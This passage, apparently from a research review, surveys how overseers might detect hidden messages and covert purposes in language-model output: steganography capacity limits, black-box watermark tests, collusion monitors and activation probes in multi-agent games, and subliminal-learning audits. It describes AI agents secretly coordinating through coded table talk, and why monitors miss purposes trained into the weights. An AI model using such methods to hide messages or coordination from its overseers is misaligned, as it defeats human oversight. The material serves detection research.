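| ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek | 97.1% | 20% |
| ChatGPT and DeepSeek (hardest pair of the five) | 97.2% | 50% |
| Gemini and DeepSeek (easiest pair of the five) | 99.9% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base and instruct versions | 96.8% | 50% |
| Four sizes of Qwen2.5 instruct models | 59.8% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B under two sampling methods (easiest pair) | 59.6% | 50% |

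Accuracy barely fell when Sun and colleagues shuffled the words of each response, which suggests that much of the difference between models lies in word choice. Accuracy also stayed above 90% when another model rephrased or translated the responses, so some of the difference must lie in the content. Instructions to write a short paragraph or to avoid formatting didn't hide the source either. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and their successors may be easier or harder to tell apart.

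The two versions of Qwen2.5-7B are the most informative case. The base version has only learned to continue text, while the instruct version has been trained further to follow instructions, which developers do openly and for ordinary reasons. If the classifier's mistakes fall equally on both versions, then by Cachin's inequality the divergence between them is at least 4.6 bits per response. This is larger than the difference that led the warden with the business letters to accuse an honest writer.

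Such large differences can make a hidden message hard to detect. Suppose five senders are all 0.1 units apart, and hiding a message moves one of them by 1 unit, at right angles to the differences between them. With k = 3, that sender's local outlier factor is about 10, which stands out clearly. If the senders start 10 units apart, the same move gives a score of about 1.005, which is almost the same as the other senders' scores.

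The outcome also depends on which models the auditor includes. In a pool of four Qwen models and one Claude model, Claude would probably look the most suspicious, because models from the same family are harder to tell apart. Adding more Claude models would change the verdict even though the suspect stayed the same. Being an outlier mainly shows that a language model has different weights or training from the others, which people usually know already. These differences also matter for consensus sampling, which releases only text on which several models agree.

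An auditor could make the senders alike by comparing copies of one model. Sampling settings make little difference to Sun and colleagues' classifiers, so honest copies should look similar even if their operators use different settings. This could expose a copy whose weights somebody has altered on a single server. But if the hidden purpose is in the shared weights, every copy has it and there is no innocent majority. If a thousand branch offices all use the letter-writing model that follows the secret, none of them stands out. If one office then switches to the version that follows the customer's tone, an auditor who compares the letters prompt by prompt will single out that office.

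Detectors for groups of AI agents (models that act through software tools) also need a supply of innocent behaviour. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to catch secret coordination between agents from different companies, such as fixing who wins each round of an auction. The detector looks for links between the agents' messages and the results, and for patterns in their timing and tool use. One test shuffles the agents' identities, on the assumption that innocent agents are interchangeable. The detector can't be used without control episodes free of collusion, which set the alarm threshold, and a model of innocent wording for each context, to compare with the agents' wording. The paper describes a planned experiment and has no measured results yet.

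### What an unknown standard costs the warden

Research on covert radio communication helps to estimate how much more a sender can hide when the warden is unsure what normal looks like. Suppose first that the warden does know that honest writers choose "but" over "however" exactly half the time, and that a sender raises his own rate to ½ + ε by changing some of his "however"s to "but". His choices then diverge from honest ones by about 2.9ε² bits per choice, or 2.9nε² bits over n choices. To keep the total below a tenth of a bit, he can add about 2 "but"s in 100 choices or about 19 in 10,000, so a hundred times as much traffic allows only about ten times as many changes.

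Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (2006) found that the amount a sender can safely hide across many files grows only with the square root of the number of files. Researchers call this the square-root law, and it also holds for radio. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) explains that the total power of background noise over n measurements naturally varies by an amount proportional to √n. A sender can hide a signal of about that size, but a warden who knows the usual noise level will detect anything much stronger.

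The square root law applies only if hiding a message disturbs the cover distribution. According to *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017), capacity grows in proportion to the traffic when the scheme is perfectly secure.

Suppose honest writers' natural rates of "but" are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, and a sender adds one percentage point to his own rate. With enough letters, the warden can establish that this writer uses "but" 53% of the time, but he can't tell whether the writer is honest or naturally uses it 52% of the time and is hiding a message. Guessing gives a false-alarm rate and a miss rate that add up to 100%, and no method can bring that sum below 95%, however many letters the warden reads. The sender can therefore keep changing one choice in a hundred, or 10,000 in a million. If the warden knew the writer's natural rate was 50%, the earlier limit would allow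 fewer than 200 changes in a million choices.

*Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer* (Sobers, Bash and colleagues, 2016) traces how this idea developed for radio. Lee and colleagues showed in 2015 that the hidden message can grow in proportion to the traffic if the warden is unsure of the noise level and only checks whether the received power exceeds a threshold. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) explains that this happens because an uncertain warden's innocent distribution is a mixture of all the conditions he thinks possible, and a sender may be able to imitate that mixture. The sender still runs some risk. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) found that the rate of hidden communication falls to zero as the sender pushes the probability of detection towards zero.

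In 2016 Goeckel and colleagues gave the warden a longer record, covering many time slots in which the sender might or might not have transmitted. This restored the square-root law. The warden can measure the noise accurately in quiet slots and compare the suspect slot with them, even if he doesn't know in advance when the sender might transmit. Similarly, if he has letters from before the writer had anything to hide, and they use "but" 52% of the time, a later rate of 53% will eventually expose the writer.

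Comparing slots works only if some of them are quiet and the noise level stays the same from one to the next. Sobers and colleagues made the noise level vary by adding a jammer, a transmitter that sends random noise at a power that changes randomly in every slot. The warden then learns nothing about the noise in the suspect slot by measuring other slots. They proved that the hidden message can again grow in proportion to the traffic, whatever detector the warden uses. Even a jammer that the warden installs to block messages can help the sender, unless the warden can subtract its noise.

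These theorems concern radio noise and apply to language models only by analogy. Comparing different models is like comparing slots with different noise levels, because one honest model's habits are a poor guide to what another's should be. Comparing a model with its own earlier replies avoids that difficulty. This can work if someone began tampering with the server last month, because the replies from before then contain no hidden messages. But if training put the hidden purpose into the weights, those weights also produced all the earlier replies, so the hidden messages have been there from the start and there are no clean replies to compare against.

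*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) shows that the amount a sender can hide depends on what the warden knows about the part of the public signal he can't predict. The warden subtracts as much of the signal as he can and tests what remains. If he knows the variance of this remainder, the square-root law holds, so the amount the sender can hide grows only with the square root of the traffic. Doubling the variance doubles that amount for the same traffic. If he remains unsure of the variance, the amount may grow in proportion to the traffic.

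Ahmadi and colleagues also mention research in which the sender stays close to some default behaviour instead of hiding in noise. They note that if the sender can choose or shape that default, the length of the hidden message may again grow in proportion to the traffic. A developer can do this with a language model, because training sets the model's default behaviour.

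## Comparing a model with itself under other conditions

A tester who has only the suspect model can still change the conditions under which it writes and see whether the output changes, as with the line about the fraud investigation in the letter-writing example. Researchers have used this idea to find watermarks in text written by language models. Others have compared blackjack games in which AI agents secretly worked together with games in which they did not.

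### What a watermark is

A watermark is a signal that a company hides in its model's text so that it can later recognise the text as its own. It is in effect a hidden message whose content is always that the company's model wrote the text. The company uses a secret key to influence which words the model picks. A program with the key can check a text for that influence, but readers without the key should notice nothing.

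Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024) asked in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* whether an ordinary customer could tell that a model has a watermark just by sending prompts and reading the replies. Earlier work had given the tester an unwatermarked copy of the model or full access to its scores, but customers rarely have either. Gloaguen and colleagues designed a separate test for each of three common families of watermark: red-green, fixed-sampling and cache-augmented.

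### Fruit and digits

Before the model picks each token, a red-green watermark uses the key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a fixed amount δ to the score of every green token. If a green token and a red token start out equally likely, δ = 2 raises the probability of picking the green one over the red one from 50% to 88% at a temperature of 1. The company's detector counts green tokens.

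A red-green watermark's lists depend only on the last few tokens. To test for one, the tester asks the model to complete a sentence with a fruit chosen at random from four. The text to be completed opens with a phrase such as "I bought" and ends with one digit repeated several times. The tester collects 100 answers for each of the 90 combinations of ten openings and nine digits. An ordinary model may prefer one fruit, but this preference should hardly depend on the digit. In a watermarked model, changing the digit changes the lists, which can make the same fruit much more or less likely.

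She takes the most popular fruit and converts its share p of the answers in each combination into log odds, log[p/(1 − p)]. She flags a combination as high or low if its log odds are more than 1.96 standard deviations from the typical value. Then she computes

count(d) = the number of openings flagged high for digit d, or the number flagged low, whichever is larger

S = largest count(d) − smallest count(d)

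If "plums" is unusually common after a row of 7s for every opening, and about as common as usual after a row of 3s, then count(7) is 10, count(3) is 0 and S is 10. To learn how large S gets by chance, she shuffles the 90 values 10,000 times and recalculates S each time. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an S at least as large as the real one.

The tester has to assume that digits make little difference to a model without a watermark. A model might have learned that people often buy three pears but rarely seven, and this preference would show up after every opening, just as a watermark would. Gloaguen and colleagues checked the assumption on seven open models without watermarks. With a threshold of 5%, the test raised a false alarm in at most 5% of runs on each model. Anyone who applies the test to a commercial model also has to assume that the model resembles those seven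 in this respect.

### Repeated stories and remembered contexts

A fixed-sampling watermark keeps the model's probabilities unchanged but replaces the random draws with numbers from a key. The key is a long list of random numbers, and each reply starts at a random place in the list. Averaged over all possible keys, the replies have exactly the same distribution as the unwatermarked model's. But a key with n_key entries has only n_key starting places, so a prompt can produce at most n_key different replies.

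The tester sends the prompt "This is the story of" 1,000 times and compares the first 50 tokens of the replies. An ordinary model should give 1,000 different texts. Under the watermark, the expected number of different texts after n queries is

R(n) = n_key · [1 − (1 − 1/n_key)ⁿ]

This comes to about 251 for a key with 256 entries and 791 for one with 2,048. A standard statistical test compares the growth in distinct replies with the straight line an ordinary model would produce.

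A cache-augmented watermark also uses the last few tokens to alter the model's choices, but the provider keeps a record, or cache, of contexts that have already come up. When a context recurs, the model samples normally. The cache is meant to keep the output close to the model's true distribution, but it also means that the probabilities can differ the second time someone asks the same question.

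The tester asks the model to copy out a random string and then pick one of two fruits. She collects 75 answers while any cache would still hold the string, and 75 more after clearing any cache before each one by waiting or switching accounts. If there is no cache, both sets should contain about the same mix of fruits.

### What the watermark tests found

Gloaguen and colleagues counted a p-value below 0.05 as a detection. The "hardest setting" column below gives the highest median p-value among each family's watermarks on Llama 2 13B.

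| Test | Llama 2 13B, no watermark | Llama 2 13B, hardest setting | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green | 0.149 | 0.014 | 0.998 | 0.638 | 0.683 |
| Fixed-sampling | 0.972 | 0.00000015 | 0.938 | 0.844 | 0.938 |
| Cache-augmented | 0.708 | 0.018 | 0.510 | 0.135 | 0.478 |

Many results on watermarked models were far stronger. For Mistral 7B with a fixed-sampling key of 256 entries, the median p-value was about 10⁻¹⁰⁵. But a low median doesn't mean the test detected the watermark in every run. For two of the three watermark settings on Llama 2 13B, the cache test detected the watermark in only 56% and 62% of runs. On Qwen2-7B, even the median p-value for the red-green test was above 0.05 in two of eight settings. The tests cost less than $3 each on average.

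The tests found no watermark in GPT-4, Claude 3 or Gemini 1.0 Pro. These models may have had none, or a kind that the tests don't cover. Google DeepMind later added a watermark, SynthID-Text, to the Gemini website and app. It works differently from the older schemes, but its bias still depends on the last few tokens. Gloaguen and colleagues ran SynthID-Text on an open model, Gemma-7B, and the red-green test detected it reliably. They found no sign of it in the Gemini 1.5 Flash API, where Google DeepMind had not claimed to use it.

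A provider can try to hide a watermark by applying it only some of the time. On Llama 3 8B, the red-green and fixed-sampling tests still detected their watermarks when the provider switched them off for every second query. The fixed-sampling test failed (p = 0.65) when the key had 2,048 entries and the provider switched the watermark off for a random 5% of tokens. At that rate, only about 8% of 50-token replies follow the key throughout, so exact repeats become rare.

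*Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* (2024) introduced another test, Water-Probe, which also relies on the consistent biases that a key produces across prompts. Water-Probe identified almost all mainstream watermarks with few false alarms. The paper recommends choosing keys more randomly to make watermarks harder to notice. Choosing among only a few keys may not be enough, since Gloaguen and colleagues still detected red-green watermarks when the provider picked one of three keys at random for each reply.

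### A watermark that leaves no irregularity

In *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) looked for a watermark that makes no detectable change to the output distribution. It should be computationally infeasible for a user without the key to tell the watermarked model from the original, even if the user chooses each prompt after studying the earlier replies.

In this construction, the model begins each reply with ordinary random draws. Once the opening is random enough that it will almost certainly never recur, the program combines it with the key to compute the numbers that decide the later draws. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The company can use the key and the opening to recompute them and check whether the rest of the text follows them.

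The tests by Gloaguen and colleagues all depend on repetition. A red-green watermark can be detected because the same few digits always produce the same lists, but the watermark considered here uses a long random passage instead of the digits, and practically no two replies share one. Stories don't repeat either, because the model samples each opening afresh. Asking for a fruit doesn't help, because a choice among four fruits contains at most two bits of randomness, too little to activate the watermark.

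Choosing prompts more cleverly would not help. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* bases its guarantee on the assumption, common to most of cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Under this assumption, no efficient test can distinguish the computed numbers from truly random ones, as any efficient test for the watermark would. The scheme is secure in Hopper and colleagues' sense, but it lacks Cachin's perfect security because the two distributions differ for any particular key. The company needs that difference to detect its own watermark.

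In 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues considered the scheme not yet practical. They tried a simpler watermark based on a similar idea and found it stealthier but weaker. Golowich and Moitra (2024) worked on undetectable watermarks that survive when someone inserts, deletes or replaces a constant fraction of the text. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* demonstrated one for images, using Stable Diffusion 2.1.

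### Card counting in table talk

Gloaguen and colleagues could vary only the prompts. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran the whole system themselves, so they could also look inside the models and choose which agents would collude. Their benchmark, NARCBench, includes a blackjack game in which four AI agents bet and chat at a table.

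In 20 of the 40 games, two of the four agents had instructions to work as a card-counting team. Before play, each pair invented its own code in a private channel, linking the count to the general style or subject of the chat. During play, one agent counted the cards and hinted at the count through casual remarks, and the other bet more when the count was favourable. In the 20 control games, all four agents played honestly.

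The correlation between the count and the betting partner's stakes, which indicates how well the codes worked, averaged 0.42, compared with about zero for everyone else. But it ranged from −0.88 to 0.95 and exceeded 0.5 in only 11 games. Rose and colleagues checked the weaker games by hand and kept them, because the agents were still trying to use their code. The collusion group therefore includes some games in which the agents tried to send hidden messages but mostly failed.

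They also gave the table talk to language models acting as monitors.

| Monitor | Collusion games flagged (of 20) | Control games flagged (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, general instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma-4 31B, general instructions | 20 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, general instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen3-32B, told about card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, told about card counting | 19 | 9 |
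| Claude Sonnet 5, also shown examples of card counting | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, shown examples of collusion in committees | 11 | 0 |

With general instructions, the monitors either missed nearly everything or flagged nearly everything. But the card counting could be detected from the text, because Claude Sonnet 5 separated the games perfectly when given examples of card counting that used different codes. An overseer could supply such examples only if she already suspected card counting.

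### Reading the agents' activations

Rose and colleagues then tried probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. They trained the probes on a different task, in which a committee of four agents chose between two options. The 50 scenarios covered subjects such as organ transplants, hiring and audits. Each had a version with two colluders pushing the worse option and a version with four honest members. After discarding runs in which the pair had not really colluded, they had 36 collusion runs to train on.

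The probe finds the direction in activation space that best separates colluders from honest agents, and an agent's score is its position along that direction. Rose and colleagues tried five ways of judging a whole group. One took the highest score, and another subtracted the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. A method called activation alignment measured how similar the agents' activations were to one another, without using the scores.

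The researchers applied the probes without retraining to the blackjack games and to six other kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. They report the AUROC, the chance that a random collusion run gets a higher score than a random control run. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The table shows the range from the worst to the best of the five methods.

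| Model | Committees | Six other kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B (three of the six kinds) | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

For every model, some method separated the collusive blackjack games from the others almost perfectly. But an overseer would have to choose the method before knowing which games were collusive, and the best method varies. On GPT-OSS-20B's blackjack games, activation alignment had an AUROC of 0.99, while subtracting the lower scores from the higher ones gave 0.40. On Qwen3-32B's six other kinds of task, alignment scored 0.48 and the subtraction 0.88. Even a method with a high AUROC can miss most collusion when few false alarms are allowed. On Llama's six other kinds of task,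 the best method caught only 38% of collusion runs at a 1% false-alarm rate.

### What else differed between the runs

The control runs should differ from the collusion runs only in whether agents collude. Rose and colleagues removed many accidental differences. In the committee task, both versions of a scenario used the same four names, and all four agents received an identical final prompt. A probe trained to separate two random groups of honest agents did no better than chance. But only the colluders had a secret instruction in their system prompt, the standing text that sets an agent's role. A probe could score well by detecting this instruction, whether or not the agent followed it.

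*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that were told to collude but refused. In committee discussions between copies of Qwen3-14B, a probe trained by the NARCBench method did not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Even a classifier given only features such as message length and speaking order separated colluders from honest agents with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers was only 0.54.

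When Mohsin and Rahman included refusers in the training data, the probe separated refusers from colluders perfectly. They then removed the instruction and the private messages from the context and recomputed the activations for the same public messages. The AUROC fell to 0.61, and to between 0.75 and 0.80 in repeats with a code-review task and two other models. The probe therefore seems to have relied mostly on the instruction.

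A cleaner comparison gives every agent the same prompt and lets each one choose whether to join the scheme. A probe trained on these choices distinguished agents that joined from those that refused in new scenarios, with an AUROC of 0.98. It still scored 0.73 on agents instructed to collude or refuse after the instruction was no longer in the context, which suggests that the activations carry some trace of the decision. However, the best version of the probe detected only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

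Mohsin and Rahman did not rerun the blackjack games, but the colluders in those games also had instructions that the honest players lacked. The probes may therefore have earned their near-perfect scores by detecting which agents had a secret assignment, rather than by finding a message in the table talk. Detecting a secret assignment would still help an overseer who can't see it, for example when an outsider has slipped an instruction into an agent's input.

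The probes did worse when nobody had told the agents to collude. Rose and colleagues tested them on a task where two agents approve or reject each other's work but a fault prevents them from checking it properly. By the researchers' labels, at least one agent colluded in 229 of 480 rounds, and the agents put this into words in only 2 of those. Three of the five methods did no better than chance, and the best had an AUROC of 0.73. Rose and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents colluded deliberately or just showed poor judgement.

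The blackjack set-up would allow a more direct test of whether the talk carries a message. Researchers could replay a hand with the same cards, replace the card counter's remark with an honest player's, and see whether the partner's bet changes. They would also need to run this test on honest players, whose bets may respond to cheerful talk too. Rose and colleagues' preferred definition of collusion similarly requires that removing the communication would stop the harmful action. They used correlation instead because an overseer can't always rerun events, but they plan to try such reruns on the committee task.

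When Mohsin and Rahman erased the probe's direction from colluders' activations during writing, collusion succeeded in 26% of attempts instead of 41%. Erasing a random direction did not cause a similar drop. Adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. The direction therefore contributes to collusion but doesn't produce it alone.

### What to vary, and what cancels out

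Testers in these studies varied the digits, the state of the cache or the instruction because they had already guessed what the hidden behaviour might depend on. A small error in the guess can spoil a test. To detect SynthID-Text, for example, the tester must repeat the digit exactly as many times as the watermark has tokens of context.

Training a probe requires less of this knowledge, but the overseer needs runs known to be honest, including some from the setting where she will use the probe. When Mohsin and Rahman set an alarm threshold to give 1% false alarms on committees and then applied it to code review, the false alarm rate rose to 2.5%. It rose to 4% when they set the threshold on code review and applied it to committees.

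A purpose that is present under every condition escapes even a tester who varies the right things. In the fruit test, the log odds of "plums" are roughly

log odds = a + b(digit) + noise

where a is the model's constant preference and b is the part that changes with the digit. Comparing digits reveals b and cancels a. Gloaguen and colleagues treat a as the model's own innocent leaning. If somebody had trained the model to favour plums after every digit, perhaps for a plum grower, the training would have changed only a, and S would be no larger than before. A red-green watermark that used the same two lists in every context would escape in the same way, and Gloaguen and colleagues have to assume that this doesn't happen.

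Control runs have the same weakness. If a developer had trained the blackjack model to hint at the count in every game, with or without an instruction, the hints would also appear in the control games, and a probe trained on the difference between the two groups would not detect them. Mohsin and Rahman found that probes respond to a collusive goal trained into some agents' weights, but they could establish this only because they also had agents whose weights lacked the goal.

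## Subliminal learning and comparison with the unaltered model

An overseer who kept a copy of a model from before the suspect training can compare the two to look for a purpose present under every condition, because the older copy should lack it. Research on subliminal learning gives some idea of how much an overseer can learn from such a copy. In subliminal learning, one language model acquires a trait by training on another's output, even though the output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in 2026.

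### Favourite animals in lists of numbers

The researchers start with a single model and give one copy, the teacher, a trait. They can train it further or tell it in a system prompt that it loves owls, thinks about them all the time and should imbue its answers with that love. They then ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers, such as 845, 778, 982, and discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.

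Another copy, the student, trains on the remaining lists without the teacher's prompt. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's favourite more often than it did before training. To check that this isn't just an effect of training on numbers, the researchers train a control student in the same way on lists from the model without the trait. Cloud and colleagues found that traits could also pass through computer code and written reasoning, and that a teacher could pass on harmful tendencies as well as a preference for owls.

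Much of the original work used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which outsiders can no longer fine-tune. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the effect in open models with 10,000 filtered replies per student. It also tested preferences for politicians. A control student based on Qwen2.5-7B named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers, while the student of a Trump-loving teacher named him in about 78%. In a similar experiment with pandas, *Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (Masud and Shefa, 2026) measured a 53% to 56% chance that the student would answer "panda", compared with 17% for the controls.

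Subliminal learning does not always occur. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Ministral 8B, and Qwen students whose teachers loved elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely than the controls to name their teacher's favourite animal. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, traced the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on. Transfer was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, and it disappeared when training could change all the weights.

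Transfer also depended on the system prompt. One student model in Nief and colleagues' study mentioned wolves in 50% of its replies under the system prompt used in its training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit a trait. This instability also means that an auditor could miss the trait by testing the student under the wrong prompt.

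### Why the student needs the same starting point

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer was weak or absent when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved that when the student starts from the same weights as the teacher, a small enough training step on anything the teacher produces can't move the student away from the teacher.

The reasoning is short. Suppose that giving the teacher its trait changes the shared starting weights by Δ. For small changes, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a matrix describing how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step has the direction

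d ≈ JᵀJΔ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · d ≈ |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the output is about. If the student had started from different weights, its outputs would also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, and the argument would fail. The theorem doesn't establish how far the student moves, or whether its behaviour changes noticeably.

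Cloud and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and a few spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns from pictures of digits. The student learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on pictures of random noise, yet it can then recognise digits. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) repeated this with many kinds of noise. With one of them, the student's accuracy was 82.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. Students whose starting weights differed from the teacher's did no better than chance.

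Later work has found exceptions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that language models can pass traits to each other even when they differ in starting weights, training data, size and design, though often more easily in one direction than the other.

### A message that nobody composed

The number lists are ordinary samples from the teacher's policy, and they carry information because the teacher differs slightly from the model it started as. Nobody has to tamper with the sampling, design a code or share a key. The owl prompt does tell the teacher to put its love of owls into its answers, but traits also pass to the student when the teacher acquired them through training, and the digit network follows no instructions.

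The model without the trait is a more promising standard of comparison than the teacher's own policy, because its probabilities differ from the teacher's. But the difference is hard to find without knowing what to look for. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a teacher that preferred pandas from control lists, and its AUROC was 0.53, barely better than guessing. The same numbers, such as 123 and 678, were common in both kinds of list.

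*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also failed to detect the signal when they asked other models to judge the data, or when they put hundreds or thousands of examples into a model's prompt. Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal, so counting how often each number occurs is unlikely to reveal it.

The signal is nevertheless strong for anyone who has the teacher's weights and exact prompt, though an auditor who already had the prompt would not need a test. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, used Olmo 3 7B to calculate how much more probable each list was with the owl prompt than without it. A single list was enough to separate the two sources with an AUROC of 0.97. In statistical theory, no other test could do better, apart from a small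 effect of the filtering.

### Scoring answers with a base model

Amram's method replaces the exact prompt with a guess and the teacher with a base model. The auditor writes a short description of an assistant, for example one that loves owls, and places it above the user's question. She then calculates how probable the base model makes the suspect's answer as a continuation. She repeats this with a rival description and takes the difference

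Λ(x) = log P(x | description A) − log P(x | description B)

where x is the answer. A positive value favours A. Nothing in the method needs training, and the auditor adds up the values from many answers to the same suspect's questions.

Adding matters because one answer provides very little evidence. For owl-loving and train-loving teachers, the AUROC was 0.62 from one list of numbers and 0.96 from 30. This is roughly what we would expect if the lists provided independent, normally distributed evidence. An AUROC of 0.62 corresponds to 0.305 on the standard normal curve, and multiplying by √30 gives 1.67, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95.

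Amram also tested two prompts that gave Olmo something closer to a hidden purpose. One told it that it secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity in this situation, so it should act helpfully and honestly. The other was the same, except that the secret wish was to become the user's closest friend. The model answered 300 questions about everyday temptations, such as what to do after receiving too much change. Amram removed answers that contained telltale words or that a judge model flagged as odd. The secretly harmful version showed no more harmful behaviour than the ordinary one, even on separate questions where harm would have been easy.

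For comparison, Amram gave two ordinary chat models the candidate prompts and the answers, and asked which prompt had produced the answers. The two models were GPT-4.1 and the Olmo model that had written the answers. The table gives AUROCs from 30 answers.

| Output | Prompts to tell apart | Base model's scores | Better of the two chat models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Owls or trains | 0.96 | 0.68 |
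| Numbers | Owls or eagles | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Numbers | Owls or no prompt | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Numbers | Secret harm or secret friendship | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Text | Secret harm or no prompt | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Text | Secret harm or secret friendship | 0.88 | 0.64 |

The model that wrote the answers did especially badly when asked to recognise its own secret-harm answers, with an AUROC of 0.36. Yet the probabilities it assigned to the answers, given the real prompts, separated the two groups perfectly. An overseer who questions a model about its own output may therefore get a worse answer than she would get from its probabilities.

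The auditor doesn't necessarily need the suspect's own base model. Qwen's base model separated Olmo's secret-harm answers from its ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.82. The Qwen chat model reached only 0.61, even when given the exact prompts. Olmo's base model did about as well on Qwen's answers as Qwen's own base model. Amram suggests that base models from different companies resemble each other because they learn from similar text, and that later training makes them less alike.

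### What the scores can't settle

The auditor has to think of the right description. When Amram offered six candidates, the base model's scores identified the right one 50% of the time using ten answers and 56% using thirty, compared with 17% by guessing. He had to leave out the description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, because the base model gives it the highest probability for almost anything a chat model writes. An auditor who included it would nearly always find nothing wrong.

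Vaguer descriptions cause false alarms. A header describing only a hidden intention that the assistant couldn't act on picked out the secret-harm answers with an AUROC of 0.95. But it also picked out the owl-loving answers perfectly, even though the owl prompt contains no secret. Amram concludes that such a header mostly detects the presence of a system prompt. The collusion probes that Mohsin and Rahman examined had the same weakness.

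The scores also overstate the evidence, which was typically only about 0.3 times as strong as Λ indicated. For some comparisons, even the sign of the total was biased. The auditor can correct this by prompting the suspect model with each description and scoring the answers, but a correction worked out for one pair of descriptions or one model can't be reused for another. The correction also assumes that a model told to have an aim writes like one trained to have it. Amram tested only hidden aims that came from prompts, and he cites work in which audits of a model trained to have a narrow secret loyalty largely failed.

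*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need the list of guesses. It searches for a prompt that makes the data as probable as possible, then puts that prompt into words. The method can recover the teacher's prompt even from data that barely changes a student's behaviour. However, the search uses the teacher's underlying model, so the auditor needs that model's weights.

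### Activations that show no trace

Even if a base model's probabilities contain evidence of the trait, comparing its average activations may not reveal it. Hadley and Gultepe gave a teacher an animal preference by adding a fixed vector for the animal to its activations, so they knew which direction to look for. They then ran an unaltered model on 512 of the teacher's lists and 512 control lists, and compared the average activations. The difference between the averages was unrelated to this vector.

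Hadley and Gultepe got better results with gradients, which describe how the model would change if it trained on the lists. In Gemma 2B, the gradients pointed noticeably towards the right animal, and in Llama 3.1 8B they did so more weakly. The method failed completely when the teacher's preference came from a prompt. Hadley and Gultepe add that they would probably not have recognised the animals without the correct vectors to compare with.

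Their explanation is that the link between owls and particular numbers is mostly an accident of how the weights turned out. To test this, they added random noise to the weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful links but create more accidental ones. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Accidental links would also explain why the student needs the same starting weights as the teacher, since another model would have different links.

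Amram's results suggest that the link isn't entirely accidental. A base model from another company wouldn't be expected to share Olmo's accidental associations, yet it could pick out Olmo's secret-harm answers. The bird experiment also suggests this. Descriptions of an owl-loving assistant separated owl lists from train lists with an AUROC of 0.91 in one run, compared with 0.85 for bird-loving descriptions and 0.72 to 0.73 for animal-loving ones. Qwen's number lists showed little of this pattern. Both accounts could be partly right, because a small meaningful component can add up over 30 answers while contributing almost nothing to a student's training or to an average activation.

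### Favoured words and learned behaviours

Madl argues that whether an audit works depends on how the network carries the trait. He trained teachers to favour a single word, such as "seven". He then trained a student on random text to match the "seven" teacher's probabilities for every other token. The student's probability of writing "seven" on neutral prompts still rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5. Madl trained all the student's weights, so this kind of transfer doesn't depend on LoRA.

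This happens because the last layer of the network has to produce scores for about 50,000 tokens from a much shorter list of numbers. Related words share much of their scoring, so raising "six", "eight" and "nine" also raises "seven". When Madl also removed the 100 closest neighbours from the training target, the probability fell to 0.03, whereas removing 100 equally common but unrelated tokens left it at 0.49. Models trained independently on similar text develop similar neighbourhoods, and a student from a separately trained model acquired the favoured words just as readily.

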